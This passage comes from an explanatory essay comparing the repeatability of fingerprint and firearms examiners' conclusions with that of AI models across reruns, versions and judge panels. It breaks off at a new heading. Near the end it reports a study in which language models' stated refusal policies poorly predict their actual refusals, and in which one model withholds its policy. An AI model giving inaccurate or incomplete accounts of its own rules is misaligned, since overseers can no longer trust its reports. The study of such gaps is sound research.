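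Dorfman and Valliant (2022) reanalyzed the results for bullets in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*. Examiners chose among six conclusions, including three kinds of inconclusive. When the same examiner judged a set twice, the two conclusions matched on 79.0% of mated sets and 64.7% of nonmated sets. When two different examiners judged the same set, they agreed on 67.8% of mated sets and 30.9% of nonmated sets.

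Some of that disagreement hardly matters, such as a change from one kind of inconclusive to another. When the three kinds of inconclusive are counted as one decision, examiners agreed with themselves on about 83% of mated sets and 84% of nonmated sets. Different examiners still disagreed on 45% of the nonmated sets, so if a suspect's gun didn't fire the bullet, whether the laboratory report clears it depends a good deal on which examiner gets the case.

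The FBI's researchers interpreted much the same figures more favourably. *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) called the decisions "reliable and trustworthy", in the sense that examiners seldom identify nonmatching items or eliminate matching ones. This is a claim about accuracy, and the raw counts support it. When examiners judged nonmated bullets twice, they repeated only 2 of their 19 initial false identifications. On mated bullets, they repeated 13 of 33 wrong eliminations and changed 8 to identifications. As with fingerprints, false positives rarely recurred, and less often than false negatives.

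### Agreement by chance

Monson and colleagues also argued that examiners agreed more often than chance would predict. To see what that means, suppose an examiner calls 90% of pairs inconclusive and excludes the other 10%, choosing at random both times. Her two sets of answers will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although she has paid no attention to the marks. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts this expected agreement:

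kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The first two rows of the table describe invented examiners with the same raw agreement. The last two use the FBI/Ames averages, with the three inconclusive categories combined.

| | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
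|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner who splits her answers evenly | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Examiner who gives one answer 90% of the time | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| FBI/Ames, mated bullets | 82.0% | 66.4% | 0.46 |
| FBI/Ames, nonmated bullets | 82.5% | 77.0% | 0.24 |

Dorfman and Valliant explain kappa with the example of an observer who watches coloured lights, sees 80% of the flashes clearly and guesses the rest in the right proportions. If the observer watches the same sequence twice, the two records agree on 88% of flashes, and kappa is 0.79, close to the share seen clearly. They think firearms examiners should reach a kappa of at least 0.8, and very few did. They also rightly quote Cohen's view that merely beating chance is trivial, because one usually expects much more of a reliable measurement.

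Their kappa cut-off of 0.8 is harder to defend, because good examiners can get a low kappa when researchers analyse mated and nonmated pairs separately. If an examiner judges 100 nonmated pairs twice, correctly excluding 99 each time but hesitating over a different pair, her decisions agree on 98% of the pairs, yet her kappa is slightly below zero. Ulery and colleagues reported simple percentages as their main measure, partly because any correction for chance requires an assumption about how examiners would behave at random.

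The FBI/Ames examiners excluded far fewer than 99% of nonmated bullets, though. With all six conclusions kept separate, expected agreement on nonmated bullets averages 56% when the researchers calculate it for each examiner, but 28% when Dorfman and Valliant treat everyone's decisions as one person's. The figures differ because some examiners eliminate freely and others nearly always answer inconclusive. Raw agreement doesn't show that part of an examiner's consistency comes from her general policy and would be there whatever bullets she received.

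### Rerunning AI systems

AI systems can give different answers to the same input partly because developers build in randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most likely next one. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely word.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark student essays, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The main set was 977 practice essays in Portuguese for a Brazilian university entrance exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. Each model marked each essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. The models were consistent. Nine reached the study's target for repeatability (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) with a single marking, and the other three needed the average of two.

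Each model was consistently too generous or too harsh. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the human marks, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. Averaging repeated marks reduces random error but not this bias. Correlation with human marks wouldn't reveal the bias, since all 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

The human marks are an imperfect standard because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, but the 219-point gap between the two models doesn't depend on them. On English essays marked by two trained raters, the raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

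Errors on factual questions can be just as persistent. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to 12 models, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 correctly every time, 20 wrongly every time, and the other 13 inconsistently. These counts imply that when it answered a question wrongly on one pass, it had an 83% chance of answering wrongly on another. Fingerprint examiners repeated 30% of their false negatives, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Rerunning a model like this one and looking for disagreement would miss most of its mistakes.

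Occasional failures matter too when people need a system to work every time. A system that is right on 97% of independent tries gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Kelly and colleagues built the set from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so models should do better on everyday questions.

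### When nothing changes except the answer

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use a model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. In one test of its stability, the model ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests, and the researchers sent exactly the same requests the next day. They had decided in advance that 99% of the rankings had to match. Only 78% did, so the model failed and they did not run the study they had planned.

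In a follow-up, repeats agreed 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% across days, so the passage of a day didn't explain the disagreements. The likely cause is that commercial servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic. Four providers had similar problems. Running a model on the researchers' own server, with software designed to prevent batch size from affecting the results, helped until other requests made the server busy.

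Most of the changes were small. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 requests, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task was close to a worst case, because many candidates were nearly tied. Fingerprint examiners have the same problem with borderline pairs, where a tiny change in how strong the evidence seems to them can change the answer. A tester should therefore choose a measure of agreement that suits the use. The relevant figure is 95% if people will act only on the top choice, and 78% if they will use the whole ranking.

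A coarse measure can also miss differences that matter. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 simulated clinical tasks, five times each with identical inputs, and compared the agents' medical orders. With Meta's Llama 3.1 at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 28 tasks the differences included a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested, and on 26 the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others.

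The benchmark still failed the agent on all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks. Someone who saw only the verdicts would have called the agent perfectly repeatable on those tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and the pass rates were poor (18% for Llama at this setting). The results are therefore weak evidence about leading systems. At a temperature near zero, neither model changed the clinical content of its orders between runs, although some orders went to the wrong part of the record system on only some runs.

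### A new version under the same name

Replacing a model with its successor can change far more decisions than rerunning the same model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, before it announced its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance.

On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. On 60 papers, the acceptance rate fell by 53 percentage points between two versions of Google's Gemini. Rerunning a single version on a sample of about two dozen papers changed between 0 and 5 of the decisions.

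Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't close the gap. The newer Opus stayed at 12% on the smaller sample, and the older one rose to 92%. Anyone who had set an acceptance threshold using the older version would have had to set a new one.

The two versions agreed more on which papers were stronger. Guo asked each version for a percentile for each paper, and the two sets of percentiles had a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. If each version had accepted its own top 30%, the two would have agreed on about 46.5 of 56 papers, compared with 32.3 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.60. Much of the apparent change of opinion about the papers is therefore a change in the model's threshold for acceptance, though the versions still disagree somewhat about which papers are stronger.

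Neither version is necessarily the better judge. Reproducibility is also poor among human reviewers of ICLR papers, where one reviewer's rating has a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. But a conference with thousands of reviewers averages over their habits, whereas one that relies on a single model applies that model's habits to every paper.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions used to mark essays, and the average mark changed detectably in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered marks by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that updated its software between two exams could easily mistake this for a sharp decline in its students' writing.

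### Whether a second opinion is independent

Laboratories ask a second examiner to check the first because two people seldom make the same mistake. If two examiners each make a given kind of error on 10% of pairs, and their errors are independent, both will err on 1% of pairs, but if they always err on the same pairs, the second examiner will catch none of the first's errors.

Ulery and colleagues estimated that when one fingerprint examiner had wrongly excluded a mated pair (two prints from the same finger), another would make the same error 19% of the time, compared with about 5.5% for mated pairs the first examiner had not wrongly excluded. Some pairs mislead many examiners, but a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's answer still catches most wrong exclusions.

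AI models might be expected to share more errors, because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten models that judge the work of other AI systems. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.21, which sounds low. But a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth shows how quickly the overlap adds up:

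n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse case, in which nine models from seven families were worth about two independent judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member.

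*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user without the answer key can't tell which one.

Some errors that models share may be faults in the test. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models all missed the same 107 medical questions, one of which referred to a figure that the test didn't include. Counting wrong answers to such questions as errors makes the models seem more alike than they are.

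Some pairs of models do differ usefully. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models difficult programming tasks, and the scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points out of 100 on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared nine models on 255 puzzles and found that their failures were strongly correlated, with all nine failing on 17 puzzles. The model that best made up for the others' failures was from an older generation, not the second-best current model.

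So a different brand name or a high score is weak evidence that one model is independent of another. Someone who wants one model to check another should run both on cases with known answers and count how often the second catches the first one's mistakes.

### What counts as the same examiner

A human examiner is the same person at the retest, even if she has learned something in the meantime. For an AI system, testers have to decide what must stay fixed. The studies give some idea of how much each change matters:

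| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Version, from Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Share of papers accepted fell from 62% to 10% (Guo) |
| Standing instructions, cut to one line | Opus 4.6 went from accepting 82% of papers to 57%; no rating by Opus 5.5 changed (Guo) |
| Reasoning effort, from very high to medium | Opus 5.5 gave the same rating to 21 of 24 papers (Guo) |
| Temperature, from 0.7 to 0 | Average essay marks moved by at most 9 points in 1,000 (Sunkavalli) |
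| Only the day | 78% of full rankings matched (Zhu and Zhang) |

"The same examiner" can sensibly be defined as the same model version with the same full prompt, settings and tools, and no memory of earlier sessions. The full prompt includes the rubric and any standing instructions that the software adds without showing the user. With all of these fixed, a rerun measures repeatability. Changing the version tests reproducibility instead, like giving the prints to another examiner. Changes to the prompt or settings are harder to classify, and Guo's results for standing instructions show that a change can have a large effect on one version and none on the next.

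Testers should also record the provider and the date, because the same model name may refer to different systems. Even then, they may not be able to repeat the test. One provider closed access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study, so that model marked the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

Users can check for such changes by keeping a fixed set of cases and running them through the system after every update. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. The fifth moved marks by only 19 points, and detecting it reliably took about 100 essays.

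## Whether examiners' recorded criteria predict their conclusions

The fingerprint retest couldn't show why examiners changed their decisions. In their 2014 white-box study, Ulery and colleagues had examiners mark what they saw on the prints before giving a conclusion. If examiners identify a print when enough minutiae correspond, as they say they do, the number of corresponding minutiae they mark should predict their conclusions.

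### Separating the number of minutiae from clarity

Each of the 170 examiners received 17 mated and 5 nonmated pairs and did not know the proportions. The pairs came from a pool of 320 that varied in how many minutiae corresponded, how clear the prints were, whether they shared a core or a delta (large landmarks in the ridge pattern), and how much distortion or a busy background complicated them.

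In casework these properties tend to occur together, because a clear print usually shows more minutiae. With ordinary prints, it would be hard to tell whether examiners were responding to the number of minutiae or to the clarity. Ulery and colleagues therefore sorted the mated pairs into 48 groups, one for each combination of four ranges of minutiae, three levels of clarity, two levels of complexity, and the presence or absence of a landmark, and found at least three pairs for every group. The resulting sample over-represents some uncommon kinds of print, but it let the researchers look at each property separately.

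Examiners marked minutiae and painted the latent in six colours to show how clear each area was. Once the exemplar appeared, they linked the features they thought corresponded and labelled each link definite or debatable. The software saved their markings from before and after the exemplar appeared.

### Predicting an examiner's conclusion from her own count

The main analysis covers 2,671 responses to mated pairs. It leaves out wrong exclusions, because an examiner excludes a finger based on differences she thinks she sees, and may do so despite plenty of agreement. In the remaining responses, the examiner either made an identification or decided she didn't have enough information for one.

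Ulery and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a number:

P(identification) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × count))

The count is the number of corresponding minutiae the examiner marked, and a and b are constants fitted to the examiners' actual decisions. The fitted curve gives about a 50% chance of an identification at seven minutiae and a 90% chance at ten. The odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1 over three minutiae, so each extra minutia roughly doubles the odds.

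To summarise how well the curve fits, the researchers treated any probability above 50% as a prediction that the examiner would make an identification. The misclassification rate is the share of responses in which this prediction differed from the examiner's decision. It measures how predictable the decisions were, not whether they were correct.

Without the examiner's markings, the best strategy is to predict an identification every time, which is wrong on 38.1% of these responses. With the examiner's count of corresponding minutiae, the best strategy is to predict an identification only when the count is eight or more, which is wrong on 6.0%. These errors are the 2.4% of responses in which the examiner made an identification with seven or fewer and the 3.6% in which the examiner had eight or more but didn't make one.

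| Information used to predict the examiner's decision | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 38.1% |
| Whether she marked a core or delta | 38.1% |
| Her rating of the difficulty | 24.1% |
| Clarity of the corresponding areas | 17.1% |
| Whether she marked any corresponding minutiae | 12.6% |
| Number of corresponding minutiae | 6.0% |
| Number of corresponding minutiae, and clarity | 5.8% |
| Number of corresponding minutiae, and which examiner she was | 3.0% |

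Part of this success is automatic, because an examiner who decides that a latent isn't worth comparing never sees the exemplar, so she marks no corresponding minutiae and makes no identification. Roughly 450 of the 2,671 responses were like this. Without them, the count would misclassify about 7% of responses against a base rate of about 26%, which is still a strong result.

Ulery and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of clarity, but found almost none once they accounted for the number of minutiae marked. Adding clarity to the model corrected about five predictions out of 2,671. This goes against the SWGFAST graph, which treats quantity and quality as separate contributions. The researchers think that clarity affects which minutiae examiners mark, and so adds little beyond the count.

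*Understanding the sufficiency of information for fingerprint value determinations* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2013) had already found a similar pattern for the earlier judgment of sufficiency, which is whether a latent could support an identification at all. In that study, 21 certified examiners marked 1,850 latents without seeing any exemplars. The number of minutiae was again the best predictor of the decision, and clarity again added little. But there was no sharp cut-off. Some examiners accepted latents with fewer than seven minutiae, and one rejected a latent with 27.

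Exceptions like these might have pointed to a subtler criterion than counting. But when three examiners reviewed 98 of the oddest cases, they thought the decision or the markings were wrong in 66 and debatable in 18. They disputed all 24 cases in which an examiner had accepted a latent with fewer than seven minutiae. So most of the exceptions look like mistakes in judging or marking the print. (The panel saw only anomalies, so its review can't show how often the ordinary-looking records were wrong.)

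A count can also predict a false conclusion. In the 2014 study, the examiner who made the only false positive error marked 14 corresponding minutiae, more than were marked in any of the other 581 comparisons of nonmated pairs. On mated pairs, examiners who marked 14 nearly always made an identification. A reviewer who checked only whether the count supported the conclusion by the profession's usual practice would have missed the error.

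### Predicting someone else's conclusion

An examiner's count is much less useful for predicting another examiner's conclusion than for predicting her own. If the count described the prints, it should be about equally useful for both. Ulery and colleagues paired examiners who had seen the same prints and used one examiner's count to predict whether the other would make an identification. The predictions were wrong 20.4% of the time, against a base rate of 39.8%. Predictions based on the first examiner's conclusion instead of her count were no better, with an error rate of 20.5%.

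An examiner who marks 10 corresponding minutiae has a 90% chance of making an identification herself, but she has to mark 17 for there to be a 90% chance that a different examiner will make one. At least one examiner marked 13 or more on most of the mated pairs, yet examiners disagreed about whether to make an identification on 61% of the mated pairs.

Ulery and colleagues also calculated a limit on how well any measurement of the prints alone could predict examiners' decisions. Such a measurement has one value for each pair of prints, so it gives the same prediction for everyone who examines that pair. Since 13.0% of decisions went against the majority for their pair, it must misclassify at least 13.0% of them. The median of all examiners' counts for a pair came close to this limit, misclassifying 13.6%.

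An examiner's own count misclassified only 6.0% of conclusions, well below the limit. This is possible only because two examiners looking at the same prints record different counts, and the one who records more is more likely to make the identification. The count therefore reflects the examiner as well as the prints.

Some examiners mark more corresponding minutiae than others. After adjusting for which prints each examiner had, the researchers estimated a standard deviation between examiners of 2.8 minutiae. That is large, given that most decisions switch from inconclusive to identification between about six and nine.

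Neumann, Champod and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in a separate project, *Improving the Understanding and the Reliability of the Concept of "Sufficiency"*, which recorded the observations of 146 examiners and trainees through a web interface. Each examiner's conclusions fitted that examiner's own observations well, but examiners differed greatly from each other.

An examiner's count could follow her conclusion so closely for two reasons, and both would produce the same 6.0%. She may make an identification because she has found more minutiae, or she may mark more minutiae because she already thinks the prints match.

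### Examiners with a 12-point rule

Some participants worked under a 12-point standard, which helps to separate these explanations. Ulery and colleagues found ten examiners who reported such a rule and whose markings conformed to it. If the rule had acted as an extra requirement, these ten should have made fewer identifications than the others. More than a third of the others had identified at least one pair with eight or fewer corresponding minutiae.

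The examiners' recorded criteria didn't predict their conclusions. The ten examiners made identifications on 69% of the mated pairs and the other 155 did so on 62%, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

The two groups differed in their markings instead. The ten examiners were much more likely to mark 12 corresponding minutiae than 11, while the others were much more likely to mark seven than six. Each group's counts jumped at the point where its members usually began to make identifications. Because the researchers had assigned the pairs at random, both groups should have found about the same range of corresponding minutiae, with no sudden jump at any particular number.

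These jumps are hard to explain if examiners always count first and decide afterwards. Ulery and colleagues suggest that an examiner may form a provisional opinion quickly, perhaps without noticing, which then affects how hard she searches and how she treats ambiguous features. She may also tidy up her markings after deciding, or document an identification more thoroughly than an inconclusive result.

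Examiners can do this without being dishonest, and the extra points may be real. But an examiner who recorded 12 points had a reason to write more down than a colleague who stopped at eight, and didn't necessarily have better evidence.

Ten examiners are a very small sample, and each judged at most 17 mated pairs, so the study can't rule out that the rule prevents some identifications. The researchers also chose the ten partly because their markings obeyed the rule, and that selection alone would remove any identifications with 11 points. The selection wouldn't explain why the ten made as many identifications as everyone else, or why examiners without a rule also had a jump, at seven points.

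England and Wales once had a stricter rule, which required 16 points before an examiner could testify to an identification. For *Review of the Sixteen Points Fingerprint Standard in England and Wales* (1996), Evett and Williams had experts from many bureaus examine ten sets of prints. Ulery and colleagues recount that examiners working under the 16-point rule avoided counts of 15. Evett and Williams concluded that a national minimum number of points was unnecessary if every examiner was competent, but they did not recommend changing the standard.

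Suppose a defence lawyer audited the records of the ten examiners with a 12-point rule. Every identification would list at least 12 points, and the rule would predict the examiners' conclusions very well. Their rate of identifications does not suggest that they demand stronger evidence than colleagues without a rule, though the lawyer might reasonably infer this from the records. A stated basis can predict its author's conclusion without independently describing the evidence or causing the conclusion. The same is true of the points that an AI system reports under a marking scheme.

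### Markings that change once the exemplar appears

The software had saved each examiner's markings from before she saw the exemplar, so the researchers could see what she changed afterwards. They report the results in Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*. Every examiner revised at least some of her markings. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the examiner added or deleted minutiae on the latent:

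| Conclusion | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 90.3% | 100% (one case) |
| Inconclusive | 55.8% | 23.3% |
| Exclusion | 40.8% | 28.1% |

Examiners changed their markings most when they made an identification, as one would expect if they were justifying a decision. But some of the changes probably occurred because a clear exemplar from the right finger helped examiners notice real features they had missed in the smudged latent. Even examiners who reached no conclusion, and so had no identification to justify, revised their markings more than twice as often when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers.

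The changes were large enough to affect borderline decisions. Examiners made 140 identifications with eight or fewer corresponding minutiae, and in 93 of them the examiner added at least one of those minutiae after seeing the exemplar. In 85, the examiner had marked fewer than six of the corresponding minutiae beforehand.

In 72% of identifications, examiners also changed minutiae in areas they had painted as clear. The study defined an area as clear only if the examiner was certain about the presence and absence of every minutia in it, so examiners were either using the colours loosely or less certain than they said.

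The false positive was the most extreme case in the study. The examiner marked 17 minutiae on the latent. After seeing the exemplar, she deleted 16, moved the other one, and added 13 new ones. She rated the comparison easy. Almost none of the 14 corresponding minutiae in her final record came from her examination of the latent alone. Of the ten other examiners who compared the same pair, eight excluded the finger and two found the comparison inconclusive.

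In the Mayfield case, the first FBI examiner similarly reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked on the latent so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. Ulery and colleagues describe the danger as circular reasoning, in which the examiner uses the exemplar to decide what is in the latent and then counts the result as agreement between them. British examiners working under the 16-point rule told Evett and Williams about a mild version of this, in which they reached an "inner conviction" and then used the exemplar to "tease the points out" of the latent.

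Still, extensive changes are a poor test for mistakes, because examiners sometimes made them and still reached correct identifications, and Neumann and colleagues observed false positives without them. They may be more useful for finding careless examiners. The examiner who made the false positive deleted an average of 7.5 minutiae per comparison, compared with a median of 0.7, and kept none of her original minutiae in 16 of her 22 comparisons. A laboratory that saved both sets of markings could have noticed this habit before it led to a mistake.

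Having to mark the features may also have changed examiners' conclusions. They sometimes judged that a latent could support only an exclusion, then made an identification from it. This happened on 26% of such latents in mated pairs, compared with 1.8% in the 2011 accuracy study, which didn't require markings. On 83 pairs that appeared in both studies, the rates were 24% and 3%.

The researchers call this suggestive, because the studies differed in other ways too. If the effect is real, it was mostly helpful, since these identifications were correct and nearly all had support from at least one other examiner. None of the 179 comparisons of such latents with a nonmated exemplar ended in an identification. But the effect, if real, also means that asking people to record their reasons can change the decisions a tester wants to study.

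### The same count from different minutiae

Two examiners can both record ten corresponding minutiae without referring to the same ten. In *Interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2016) grouped marks that lay within 0.38 millimetres of each other, slightly less than the usual distance between ridges, and treated each group as one minutia. For each minutia an examiner marked on the latent, they then calculated how many of the other examiners had marked it too.

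On average, 63% of the other examiners had marked the same minutia, but this depended heavily on clarity. When an examiner marked a minutia in an area she considered clear, a median of 82% of the others had marked it too, compared with 46% in areas she considered unclear. Both medians come from the first stage, before examiners saw the exemplar, so the exemplar can't explain the disagreement.

Examiners who reached the same conclusion agreed more about which minutiae matched, but still often differed. When two examiners both made an identification and one had matched a particular minutia, the other had also matched it 76% of the time in clear areas and 57% of the time in unclear areas.

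A good print contains more than enough minutiae, so two examiners can support the same conclusion with different selections. Many examiners would say that different selections don't matter as long as they agree about the source, but they can matter on borderline prints, where the conclusion may depend on whether a smudge is a ridge ending. Nobody can look up the right answer to such a dispute, because the researchers know which finger made the latent but have no independent record of which of its minutiae are visible in the smudged impression.

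The records for exclusions were much worse. The instructions told examiners to mark any discrepancy they had used to exclude a finger, yet they marked one in only 29% of exclusions. Examiners agreed on the location of discrepancies hardly more often than chance would predict. About 11% of the minutiae that one examiner marked as discrepant were ones that other examiners had marked as corresponding.

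A plausible reason, according to Ulery and colleagues, is that an examiner may exclude a finger because the overall flow of the ridges looks wrong, which she can't mark as a point on the screen. Her conclusion may be sound, but a reviewer has almost nothing in the record to check.

### Personal thresholds and eye movements

Examiners might disagree because they see different things, or because they see the same things but require different amounts of agreement between prints. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, tried to measure the second kind of difference without relying on anyone's markings. They estimated how much information a latent held from the share of other examiners who had accepted it, then checked whether some examiners were consistently stricter or more lenient than that estimate would predict.

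Some examiners were stricter than others. For latents that divided examiners in the 2011 study, predicting that each examiner would agree with the majority was wrong 19% of the time. Accounting for how often each examiner generally accepted latents lowered this to 14%. The same adjustment lowered the misclassification rate from 20% to 15% for exclusions of nonmated pairs, but only from 20% to 18% for identifications of mated pairs. Personal strictness therefore seems to explain less of the disagreement about identifications, the conclusion that matters most in court.

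Hicklin and colleagues call these implicit thresholds. They don't claim that examiners have explicit rules in mind, and they suspect that examiners couldn't put all their criteria into words. Much of the remaining disagreement came from the inconsistency on borderline prints seen in the retest.

Some disagreement also comes from the choice of categories, as the retest had suggested. In a later study, Hicklin and colleagues let 121 examiners say whether a conclusion was borderline or which way an inconclusive leaned. On the usual three conclusions, two examiners agreed exactly 59% of the time and gave opposite answers 7% of the time. On the finer seven-conclusion scale, they agreed exactly 40% of the time and gave opposite answers 3% of the time.

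(The pairs in this later study were deliberately difficult, and more than one examiner sometimes made the same false identification. Hicklin and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier suggestion that blind verification would have caught all such errors.)

An examiner might report too little agreement because what she found fell below a threshold, or because she looked in the wrong place. Markings can't show that she looked in the wrong place, because examiners who fail to find a match often mark nothing. In the white-box study, examiners had marked no corresponding minutiae on 42% of inconclusive results for mated pairs.

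The later study therefore tracked examiners' eyes while they worked. Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, analysed 1,444 difficult comparisons of a latent with an exemplar. They concentrated on missed identifications, in which an examiner did not identify a pair that the consensus of other examiners did. They considered four explanations:

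- She made only a cursory comparison, perhaps because the overall pattern looked wrong.
- She compared the wrong part of the exemplar.
- She found the right part but mistook a distortion for a real difference.
- She found the right part and saw the agreement, but required more of it.

The last two should produce eye movements much like those of an examiner who makes the identification, while the first two should produce different ones. Eye movements did differ, on average, when examiners missed an identification. Examiners spent less time on these comparisons, visited fewer regions of the prints and made fewer attempts to match one area with another. When they wrongly excluded the finger, they were also more likely to have looked at different regions and tried to match areas that didn't correspond.

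"Insufficient agreement" can accurately describe what an examiner found but mislead readers about why she found so little. A lawyer will probably assume the examiner weighed the matching features and judged them too few, when she may have failed to locate matching features that were there.

The direction of cause is also uncertain here, because an examiner might stop early after deciding that the prints don't match or that the latent is too poor to use. Eye tracking is also too imprecise to show which minutia an examiner is looking at, so it can't show how she interpreted a particular smudge. But it does provide a record of the examination that doesn't depend on the examiner's own account.

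### How much of this is poor record-keeping?

The variation in markings may exaggerate how differently examiners see the prints. The software and instructions in the white-box study were new to many participants. Many laboratories don't require examiners to mark features, or require it only for a database search. The companies that sell the search systems often train people not to mark minutiae near cores and deltas. Some examiners are used to marking just enough on the latent to show that it's worth comparing. One participant deleted her markings whenever she excluded a finger, and another routinely deleted all markings and started again once the exemplar appeared.

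A panel of examiners reviewed a sample of the revisions and thought most were reasonable. Some participants had apparently noticed a feature at the start but marked it only when they needed it. The panel also found a few features that nobody could have detected in the latent without the exemplar.

Training seems to help examiners agree. Ulery and colleagues cite a finding by Langenburg, a fingerprint researcher, that Dutch examiners marked fewer minutiae than American ones and agreed with each other more. He attributed this to training and procedures that reward examiners for marking minutiae that their colleagues will also mark. If he is right, at least some of the variation among American examiners comes from habits that laboratories could change.

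Ulery and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the variation comes from differences in what examiners saw and how much from differences in what they recorded. But poor records can't explain everything. Examiners also disagreed about conclusions in the 2011 study, where they didn't have to mark anything. If examiners had all seen the same features and marked them carelessly, the carelessness would have made their counts worse at predicting their own conclusions, yet those predictions were wrong only 6.0% of the time.

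Bad record-keeping could explain that figure only if it varied with the conclusion, for example because examiners mark features thoroughly when they make an identification and sketchily when they don't. This is quite likely, and it may account for much of the difference between predicting one's own conclusion and predicting someone else's. But the conclusion would then be shaping the record. Unfamiliar software is an even less likely explanation for the jump at 12, which appeared only among examiners with a 12-point rule.

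Standard rules for marking would make it easier to compare examiners and to spot those whose records change too much. But even if every examiner marked a latent identically, the profession would still lack a criterion for an identification. The Forensic Science Standards Board's *FRS Research Need Assessment of Features* (2015), a statement of research priorities for fingerprint work, identifies the obstacle as not knowing how much weight each type of feature deserves as evidence.

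## Whether AI systems' stated criteria predict their decisions

In the white-box fingerprint study, an examiner's conclusion could have influenced her markings. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking an AI system for its criterion in one session and testing its decisions in another.

### Stated rules for harmful requests

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request, from burglary instructions to unauthorised legal advice. For each kind, a model answered five questions: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether phrasing matters, and how it would sum up the policy in one sentence. Another model, acting as a judge, then sorted each stated policy into one of four types:

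- Absolute: refuse every request of this kind.
- Conditional: refuse unless a stated condition holds, such as an educational purpose.
- Adaptive: the same, except that framing (a fictional setting, for example) also matters.
- Opaque: too vague to test, or no policy given.

In separate sessions, Mittal sent the models actual requests and collected 47,496 responses. A program used the type of rule to predict whether the model would refuse, and the consistency score is the share of predictions that came true:

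consistency = responses that match the prediction ÷ responses the rule makes a prediction about

For example, GPT-4.1's stated rule was to refuse unconditionally to help with threats and intimidation. It refused 72 of 207 such requests, so its score for that category was 0.348. A model's overall score is the average over all categories with a testable rule.

| Model | Absolute rules, out of 45 | Categories with no testable rule | Overall consistency |
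|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 | 0 | 0.245 |

The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no testable rule for 29% of categories. When Mittal asked about hate speech, for instance, it only apologised and declined to share its policy. A model can't break a rule it hasn't stated, so the missing rules make o4-mini look better than it should. If those categories count as zero, its score falls to 0.568, about the same as GPT-4.1's.

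### What the consistency scores measure

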